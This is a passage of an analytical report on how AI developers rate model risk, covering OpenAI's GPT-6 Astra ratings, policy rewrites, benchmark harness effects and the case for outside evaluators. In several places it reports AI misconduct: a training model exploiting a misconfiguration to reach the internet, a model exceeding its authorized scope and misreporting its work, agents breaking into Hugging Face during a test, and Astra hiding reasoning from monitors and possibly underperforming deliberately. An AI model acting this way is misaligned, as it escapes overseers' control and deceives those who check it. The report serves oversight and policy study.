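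By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in browser software disclosed between June and August. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account.

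A company that wanted a lower rating could have disputed this evidence. The threshold requires working attacks on "many" hardened critical systems, and the expert assessments OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI could have kept Astra at High while it studied the question, but it chose the tier with more required safeguards.

Delays were the largest burden on OpenAI. It paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It also delayed Astra's release and restricted access to it. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost of its new monitoring directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. If monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed for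 each task, a fixed supply of chips will do about 83% as much work as before (1/1.2).

These setbacks can't all be attributed to rating Astra honestly, because the rating followed an incident. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI says Astra was not involved. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the break-in and Astra's possible Critical rating as evidence of growing risk, and OpenAI later linked the two-week pause to the break-in. Some of the delay would probably have happened whatever Astra's tier. A low rating would also have been much harder to defend that summer than a year earlier.

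OpenAI's compliance with its own rules is harder to assess. Its 2025 framework left the safeguards for the Critical tier unspecified, and the company said it expected to update the document before any model reached that tier. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, Constantin reported, and two weeks later it rated Astra under the old definitions. It published a description of Astra's safeguards and judged them sufficient. OpenAI had committed to halt development until it had specified a Critical standard, so its compliance depends on whether a description of what it did can serve as that standard.

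### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorized scope or at telling users what kind of work it had done. OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later.

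This decision also followed an incident, reported in IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. On 20 September a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI later said the stoppage had hurt its competitive position, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

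Shelving a model is a costly act of restraint, but OpenAI did it here because of the model's behavior, not its risk tier. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product, and OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. The episode shows that OpenAI will give up a flagship release when it is dissatisfied with a model's conduct soon after a public failure. It provides less evidence that the company would accept an unwelcome risk rating without a recent failure.

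### Changes to the policies

OpenAI's April 2025 revision made its policy stricter in some places and looser in others. It required safeguards against misaligned models inside the company, which the commentary on the revision described as much better than the old version's single sentence on alignment. It also removed persuasion from the list of tracked dangers. Under the old policy, a model would have been rated Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief contrary to their own interests.

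OpenAI explained that persuasion didn't fit its new definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would deal with them through rules on its models' behaviour, a ban on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review, answers that OpenAI still needs its own response even if society must respond too. A model that met the old Critical definition could surely cause severe harm, so the critic has a point. But OpenAI had released no model near that level, so the change only freed it from a burden it might have faced later.

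OpenAI has since partly restored the subject. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), a separate document published in May 2026, includes harmful manipulation among its risk areas. It explains how the company's practices fit California's law and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, so an outside requirement may have prompted the change.

The same revision let OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm the facts, publicly acknowledge the change, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it would have to remain more protective than the other developer. Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies took competitors' models into account in some way in their policies. Anthropic at first did so only for an "extreme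 emergency", but by October 2024 its policy required only that a competitor be about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Google, by contrast, deleted a line in September 2025 that made its safeguards depend on whether others adopted similar ones, though it kept a narrower provision on security.

Anthropic and OpenAI argue that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if an equally dangerous model is available without them. Williams and colleagues accept the intuition but doubt that companies can apply it safely. A developer can't easily assess a competitor's model or see all of its protections. Some harms also grow with the number of users, so a popular product that copies a small competitor's lax standards adds risk. Small increases compound too, so if companies dismiss a 5% increase in risk as negligible ten times, the risk ends up 63% higher (1.05^10).

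These clauses also give developers a new reason to skew risk ratings, because a company that wants to relax its safeguards benefits from rating a competitor's model as highly dangerous and poorly protected. No developer is publicly known to have done this.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and removed the most demanding promise in the industry, which was to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Karnofsky explained that the old policy created pressure to underrate models. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead", Gallagher reports. She adds that Anthropic had already published a thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy California's law. The state could therefore never enforce the pledge to pause, and Anthropic could drop it without legal consequences.

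After dropping the pledge, Anthropic still delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, and said it had decided to do so independently of any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Because the delay was voluntary, the company could end it at any time.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. They called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The institute campaigns for stronger action on AI risk, and its panel included prominent advocates of that view, so this wording is to be expected. But the finding that Anthropic removed its pledge doesn't depend on the panel's opinions.

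### How much the policies commit developers to

Even a policy that never changes may not constrain its developer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51%.

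The low scores come partly from the high standard, since aviation has had decades to develop its methods. The comparison with peers is fairer because it uses only measures that some AI company has already promised. The gap between the median score and the combined best practice was widest in governance (who decides and who checks), at 20% versus 75%. Seven of the twelve policies scored zero on internal audit.

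Stelling and colleagues found that most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including a pause in development. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. If a policy requires only that the remaining risk be "acceptable", a developer can hardly violate it, and outsiders can't predict what the developer will do.

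The scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did. A company with a vague policy may behave well, and Anthropic changed its mind despite having a relatively specific policy. The 34% score is for a policy that Anthropic has since replaced, so it can't be used to judge the current version.

### Why a new rule can do the work of a false rating

If a model's dangerous capability reaches a tier's threshold, a developer that wants to avoid the cost of the safeguards can falsely report a lower capability. It can also raise the threshold, stop tracking that kind of danger, or weaken the tier's requirements. Each option leaves the same model on sale with fewer safeguards.

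In the earlier payoff example, a false rating spared the invented developer a delay that would have cost about $1.08 billion, but exposed it to a large fine. If the developer instead rewrites its policy before the release, it breaks no rule, so the chance of a fine is close to zero. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that California's law calls for a company to adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it, "changing it as needed". The rewritten policy also applies to later models, so if five of them would each have faced the same delay, the developer saves about $5.4 billion.

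Developers risk more scrutiny when they rewrite a rule than when they score a model leniently, because outsiders can read the rule but might never notice the leniency. Critics noticed within days that OpenAI had reinterpreted its framework. But every rating under the new rule can be honest, and an inspector who checks the ratings against the current policy will find nothing wrong.

Companies also have good reasons to revise policies that they wrote before the dangers existed. The timing of a revision helps to show whether it was made for good reasons or for convenience. OpenAI's clarification about autonomy looks worst by this measure, because OpenAI issued it alongside the model that it exempted. Anthropic acted as its models approached a burdensome tier, and Karnofsky said openly that the burden was a reason. OpenAI's removal of persuasion looks more innocent because no model was close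 to the threshold.

No developer made a tier harder to reach in these cases. OpenAI stopped rating persuasion and narrowed what a High cyber rating required, and Anthropic removed the most burdensome consequence of falling behind. The record therefore gives limited support to the suspicion that developers rate their models too low on risk, and more support to the view that they have made high ratings less burdensome to give.

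## What outside classification would change

Developers both write the rules for their risk tiers and assign the tiers, so they would keep most of their discretion even if outsiders checked every test score. In an outside classification, a body that neither builds nor sells the model decides its rating. To do this fully, the body would need the power to run the tests, set the threshold, assign the rating and enforce its consequences.

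### Four powers

The hypothetical model from earlier solves 45% of a set of hacking tasks with ordinary prompts and 65% with the best methods, and 60% counts as High. An outside tester with enough time and access would find the 65% result, so the developer could no longer misreport it or miss the ability through lack of effort. But the developer could still raise the threshold to 70%, which would keep the model below High.

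Even if an outside body also fixes the threshold at 60%, the developer could still decide, after weighing all the evidence, that the tasks were unrealistic and the model isn't High. OpenAI's framework allows this kind of holistic judgement. If outsiders assign the rating, the developer's wishes no longer affect that judgement, although the outsiders may have biases of their own.

A developer could accept a High rating from an outside classifier and still decide that it requires very little. OpenAI's critics think something like this happened with GPT-5.3-Codex, when the company said that a High cyber rating didn't by itself require safeguards against misalignment. To prevent this, someone needs the authority to decide what the rating requires and to stop a release that falls short.

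| Power held by an outsider | Shading it removes | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Running the test | Misreported scores and weak elicitation | Move the threshold or explain the score away |
| Setting the threshold | Convenient definitions and rewritten tiers | Test too gently or read the results leniently |
| Assigning the rating | Motivated judgement in close cases | Control the evidence, or weaken what the tier requires |
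| Enforcing what follows | Ignored or reinterpreted safeguards | Report low scores, if it still runs the tests |

A regulator with strong enforcement powers but no access to the model would enforce whatever rating the developer reported. An AGI scale leaves little to enforce, since calling a model AGI no longer changes what OpenAI owes Microsoft. The important questions for that scale are who runs the test and who decides what counts as passing.

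### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize ran its ARC-AGI-3 games on GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model each screen, passes on its moves and controls how much it remembers between them. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own memory features to keep the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and to condense long sessions instead of cutting them off.

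| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. Astra did far better using OpenAI's memory features with no reasoning than it did at maximum reasoning effort without them. The better run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

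OpenAI made its case for these settings five weeks before the launch, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It explained that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on the memory features it uses in its own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

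OpenAI has a point, because paying Astra users get the version with a memory. ARC Prize wants to compare companies on equal terms, and it believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes. The Provider Adapter score is therefore a better measure of the product, while the Standard score better measures what the model can do without help designed by its developer. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, with labels.

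Press coverage left out the labels. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely quoted comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that it had printed the same comparison. The quoted gap was 92.1 percentage points, but on the Standard harness alone it was 54.9, so about 40% of the quoted improvement came from changing the harness. TNW's headline, however, overstates the harness's role. Similar settings got Sol only to 38.3%, so good memory features don't produce a score of 99.9% without a much better model.

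A smaller discrepancy may have a similar explanation. Live Science reports that a draft OpenAI gave journalists listed 98.6%, while the published announcement listed 99.9%. ARC Prize's results were 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the best of six runs.

ARC Prize could run the test and decide which conditions to report, but it did not control how OpenAI presented the results. OpenAI's launch page says that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" without mentioning the other result in that sentence. ARC Prize did limit what anyone could claim from the score by announcing, when it launched the benchmark, that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, because the games follow fixed rules and have definite endings, unlike most of life. An outsider's warning like this is more persuasive if it comes before a model has passed.

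The comparison with people also depends on the human baseline. Astra's 62.7% looks like a clear failure if the baseline is ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve all the environments. But the score also rewards using few moves, and OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Astra was tested on a different, semi-private set, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but it may have outplayed a typical person even with the Standard harness.

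### Other outside measures of generality

*A Definition of AGI*, the 2025 scale by Hendrycks and colleagues, is stricter about memory. GPT-5 scored 57% overall but, like GPT-4, got zero out of ten for storing long-term memories. The researchers warn that developers can hide this weakness by giving a model very long inputs. Features that condense a long session might therefore add little to Astra's score for storing memories, even though they added 37 points on ARC-AGI-3.

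This scale leaves a developer much less room to choose a flattering definition, because its parts and their weights are fixed and most of the tests come from research on human intelligence. But the published scores are for models released well before Astra, and an outside scale can't correct a claim made at launch unless someone promptly scores the new model. The scale is also not entirely outside the industry, since Hendrycks has advised xAI, one of OpenAI's competitors.

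Outside scales can change too. Live Science reports that Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, level with Sol and behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On 7 September, four days after Astra's launch, Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.3 of the index, on which Astra and Fable 5.1 shared the lead with 53. Astra drew level because Artificial Analysis had changed what it measured. Artificial Analysis had no obvious reason to favour OpenAI, but a developer that wanted to quote an outside score could have picked either version.

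### Cybersecurity: outsiders found less than OpenAI did

OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, yet Irregular concluded that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The system card includes the same finding and reports that Astra solved none of the seven challenges in Irregular's most difficult group, Elite.

OpenAI's own experts got a different result in the browser and operating-system tests that supported the rating. They gave Astra source code but no hints. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

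The test conditions may account for the difference. OpenAI ran Astra at its highest reasoning setting with web access and up to 64 copies working in parallel on one target. Irregular's test environments had no public internet access, and its suite covered 226 challenges, from databases to mobile phones. Seven failures on the Elite challenges are also weak evidence that the model can't solve them. A model with a 25% chance of solving each one would fail all seven about 13% of the time.

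Irregular's difficulty levels aren't exact either. It grouped the challenges by how hard it predicted they would be, but Astra solved 39% of the Hard ones and only 30% of the Medium ones. Sol also did slightly better on Hard than on Easy. Predicting what will be difficult for a model takes judgement, and outsiders can get it wrong as easily as developers.

If Irregular had assigned the rating on its own results, Astra might well have ended up at the lower rating of High, which would have spared OpenAI some expensive safeguards. A model can reach Critical by building zero-day exploits for hardened targets, or by carrying out novel attacks on such targets from start to finish with only a broad goal. OpenAI's danger rating went beyond the outside results, as one would expect if danger ratings sell, or if OpenAI simply tried harder than Irregular. The public can't check OpenAI's stronger result,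 because OpenAI has not named the browser or the operating system, since they may still be vulnerable.

### Biology: agreement on the same test, disagreement on others

OpenAI and an outside evaluator, SecureBio, got nearly the same result when they both tested Astra on SecureBio's virology troubleshooting questions. OpenAI reported 55.8%, or 63.1% if refusals count as correct, which implies that Astra refused about 7.3% of the questions. SecureBio reported 57.8% but excluded refused questions. Excluding them from OpenAI's result gives 55.8/0.927, or about 60.2%. The remaining gap of 2.4 points could easily come from chance or from differences between the versions they tested.

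In other tests, OpenAI found little or no progress from Sol to Astra on most measures for the Critical tier in biology, whereas SecureBio found gains on longer tasks that a model carries out by itself. In one, an AI agent has to rebuild biological AI models from published papers. A version of Astra without the usual refusals reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol. Astra was also among the first models SecureBio had tested that could design plausible proteins within the time allowed. OpenAI published these results in its own system card, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide the evidence that its model was more dangerous.

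Outside results need checking as well. On 30 October OpenAI corrected one of SecureBio's scores for Astra from 61.6% to 59.2%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). Astra had used web search in the original run, but the models it was compared with had not. The lower score made Astra look slightly less capable, but it had scored below Sol on that test even before the correction.

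The reported disagreement between OpenAI and the firm Sequitur Research over GPT-6.2 Astra is weaker than it sounds, because Sequitur ran a different kind of test. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, reads the system card as showing very little progress in biological capability since GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's own tests, and says that Sequitur "reached a different conclusion, finding large improvements". *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the card's description of Sequitur's test as an exploratory evaluation of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out alone. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in simulation and design a way to check the results.

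A model can improve at running a simulated laboratory without improving at answering virology questions. The other outsiders did not see a general leap either. SecureBio found "mixed changes relative to earlier models", and two experts thought the new model was weak at coming up with threats. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 System Card separates the evaluations behind the High and Critical ratings from "additional informational assessments", and Sequitur's test appears to be among the latter. OpenAI can therefore publish an outsider's worrying result without having said what result would change the rating. An outside body with the power to assign ratings would have to decide how much such a test counts.

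### Would different thresholds have changed the rating?

OpenAI sets the biology thresholds itself and admits that this is difficult. For three new tests of the Critical tier, it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The scores suggest that replacing two older tests didn't keep Astra out of the Critical tier.

| Test for the Critical tier in biology | Astra's best score | OpenAI's threshold |
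|---|---|---|
| Predict which altered virus shells will assemble | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Predict how mutations change a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Rank how well bat coronaviruses enter cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Predict how a virus will evolve (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |
| Retired: pick out the protein that binds its target | 0% | 30% |
| Retired: design DNA that beats a standard tool | 11.3% | 90% |

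Astra fell short on the retired tests by even more than on the current ones. An outside body would have had to lower the thresholds on two of the current tests by a third or more for Astra to pass them, but a 12% cut would have been enough on the virus-shell test. Outsiders might reasonably have chosen different tests altogether, but moderate changes to these thresholds would have left Astra below Critical.

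### An experiment with pollution auditors

These comparisons come from testers whom OpenAI invited. There is better evidence from the Indian state of Gujarat on whether it matters who hires the inspector. Certain polluting factories there had to commission a yearly environmental audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment involving 473 factories, conducted with the state's pollution regulator.

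The researchers randomly selected about half of the factories for a new system, while the rest continued to hire their own auditors. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers made unannounced visits to some of the factories to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

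Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the dust and soot from their chimneys. Independent measurements put the true share at 59%. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, and one would look for similar bunching in AI developers' danger scores. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Some of the same audit firms worked under both systems and were more honest under the new one, so hiring better people does not fully explain the improvement.

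Factory emissions then fell by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. Both groups faced the same legal limit and the same regulator, so the experiment isolates the effect of who controls the test. It shows that an outsider who nominally has that control may be of little use if the company being tested can hire someone else next year.

The Gujarat researchers changed several things at once, so their results can't show how much random assignment would achieve without central payment or rechecks. An AI regulator that copied only one of these changes would be guessing at its effect. Random assignment would also be harder in AI, because only a handful of organizations can test an advanced model for biological or cyber risks, whereas Gujarat had many auditors and hundreds of factories. If only two testing organizations are qualified, each knows it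 will probably be assigned to the same developer again soon.

Outside classification would make rechecks easier to apply. Suppose an evaluator reports results for 40 tasks and falsifies 5 of them. A second team that repeats 8 randomly chosen tasks has about a 69% chance of including at least one with a falsified result. One mismatch wouldn't prove dishonesty, because AI models don't perform identically every time, but the evaluator would know that someone might check the results.

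Testing need not be expensive. ARC Prize's twelve runs of Astra, at six levels of effort on two harnesses, cost about $360,000 in total. A small levy on developers could pay for many such tests, although laboratory trials with people would cost far more.

### Credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies show what can go wrong when companies pay for their own ratings. These agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. Investors paid for the ratings until the 1970s, when the agencies began charging the companies and governments that issue the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974.

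Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings four years before Standard & Poor's did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses that gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's. Once Standard & Poor's charged issuers too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The rise was concentrated among bonds with a greater conflict of interest, such as those likely to bring the agency larger fees.

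An issuer can also shop around for a rating. Suppose three agencies are honest but imprecise, and each has an independent 20% chance of rating a weak bond too favourably. An issuer that gets all three ratings and publishes only the best will have an overly favourable rating about 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). A developer that asked three laboratories to test its model and published only the most reassuring report would have the same advantage. To prevent this, developers would have to announce each outside test before it begins and publish every result.

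Governments made the problem worse by building ratings into their rules. Banks could hold less capital against highly rated bonds, so a top rating became valuable even to buyers who didn't believe it. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that Moody's gave its top rating to an average of 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them. A binding AI rating would likewise be worth more to a developer than an advisory one, giving the developer more reason to pressure the evaluator. It would therefore matter more that developers neither choose nor pay the evaluator.

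### Who holds these powers now

Most current arrangements give outsiders the power to run tests and little else.

| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays | Access | What is binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | The government | By agreement with the developer | Nothing |
| Laboratories that test before a release | The developer chooses; funding varies | Days or weeks with a near-final model | Nothing beyond any contract |
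| Embedded evaluators | The developer invites them | Inside the company | A public promise |
| White House accord | The company appoints an auditor | Up to the company | Nothing in law |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, for its own tests | The Commission can demand it | Fines, and orders to restrict or withdraw a model |
| California's SB 53 | No outside evaluator required | Published documents and reports to the state | Following the developer's own framework |

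Government institutes come closest to Gujarat's independent auditors, since taxpayers fund them and the developer can't replace them with a more agreeable competitor. But a developer can limit their time or access. The UK institute did not finish testing how well monitors could track Astra when it works as an agent. In the institute's long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing. OpenAI reports both problems in the system card, and the institute made no overall claim about whether Astra could be monitored.

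Private laboratories often work to short deadlines. SecureBio delivered its final report 18 days after first getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI released the model four days later. That was enough time to find and fix a faulty safeguard, but it would have been very little for disputing a rating.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing third-party evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a company would see more than those outside it. They could watch a model during training, notice which tests the developer decided not to run, and compare the published rating with what staff say among themselves. But the company that invites these evaluators can also ask them to leave, and neither promise gives them the power to assign a tier.

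The White House accord of 29 September is similarly weak. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described this as an agreement to "self-police". An auditor could check whether a company follows its own policy, but the company could still write a policy that is easy to follow.

The European Union has gone furthest toward a binding outside classification. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the European Commission decides, and it can classify other models on its own initiative. The Commission can demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to test it, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Under the Act's timetable, the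 Commission's power to fine the developers of such models began on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk applications such as hiring software.

A count of computing operations is hard to distort because it leaves little to interpret. It is also a crude measure of danger, since it puts the broad office assistant and the exploit specialist from the earlier example in the same class if their training runs were the same size. Developers still make the finer distinctions. Those that sign the Act's code of practice define their own risk tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable, subject to the Commission's supervision. They also agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed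 the code, but Meta refused.

American states have relied mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any. Its fines alone are too small to deter a large developer, as the earlier break-even calculation showed. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports, and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. A bill introduced in Illinois in 2025, HB 3506, proposed yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. Each developer would have hired its own auditor, much as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment.

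### Access, expertise and capture

An outsider's rating depends heavily on which version of a model the developer provides. In October, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organizations. Infobae reports that it is GPT-6 Astra with no further training, but set to refuse fewer questions. On the 60-question laboratory test that OpenAI adjusts for refusals, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3%, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%.

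An outsider who tested only the public version of Astra would have found it far below the 80% threshold for High, while one who tested the less restricted version would have called it a close case. OpenAI's adjustment also put GPT-Rosalind-6 above the threshold, at 85%. Any law that empowers outsiders to run tests should therefore require developers to give them a version that rarely refuses. Otherwise, a developer could lower a model's danger rating by training it to refuse test questions.

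Qualified people are also scarce. OpenAI brought together 25 scientists and biosecurity experts to help it think through the Critical tier in biology. A public body would need many of the same people, and some of them would already have advised the companies. Hiring the companies' former staff would add expertise, but those staff might hope to return. An evaluator that relies on a developer for early access also has a reason to stay on good terms. In its report on Astra, Irregular thanks OpenAI for its "commitment to testing and security", and OpenAI's launch announcement quotes the president of ARC Prize praising the model. Both organizations also published results that were less convenient for OpenAI, so neither statement is evidence of bias. But the public would find it easier to trust such praise if the law guaranteed the evaluator's access.

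Outside evaluators can't publish everything. Irregular withheld details of the flaws Astra found so attackers couldn't use them, and SecureBio can't publish instructions for getting around DNA screening. The public then has to trust the evaluator instead of the developer. A second team with the same access could repeat the secret tests and publish only whether it agreed. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, which could mislead an outside evaluator as easily as a developer.

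### Whether binding ratings would make developers more secretive

A developer may skip a test if it expects a bad result to be expensive. In the earlier invented example, a higher tier cost the developer about $1.08 billion in delay. If an optional test has a 20% chance of putting the model in that tier, its expected cost is about $216 million. The developer would run it only if the information were worth more than that, or if it cared about safety for its own sake. Binding ratings that depended on voluntary tests would therefore penalize the companies that tested most thoroughly.

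If every model above a certain size had to go through the same tests, a developer couldn't lower its expected tier by skipping one. It could still train a model just below the size limit, or delay a model's release and use it only inside the company. Much of the danger from AI research ability arises before release, so a rating system would have to cover internal use as well. California's law is a small step toward this, since it requires large developers to send the state government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

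Developers might also become less frank in writing. OpenAI reported in its card for Astra that the model had become better at hiding its reasoning from monitors, and that OpenAI probably could not reliably detect deliberate underperformance. A company that expected a regulator to use such findings against it might describe them more vaguely or stop doing the research. Informal cooperation could suffer too. When SecureBio found a safeguard faulty, OpenAI fixed it without a dispute, perhaps because SecureBio had no power to penalize the company.

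However, OpenAI decides for itself how frank to be and could become less frank at any time without a new law. The factories in Gujarat reduced their emissions in response to honest audits, as well as trying to hide them. A developer that knows it will get a high rating whatever it says has more reason to spend money on safeguards than on arguments about the score.

American aviation protects frank reporting under strict rules. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which can't punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration enforces the rules, but a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. AI developers could have a similar channel for unexpected findings, separate from the required tests that determine a model's tier. The protection would have to exclude deliberate concealment, and it couldn't let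 a developer keep selling a model after reporting that it was dangerous.
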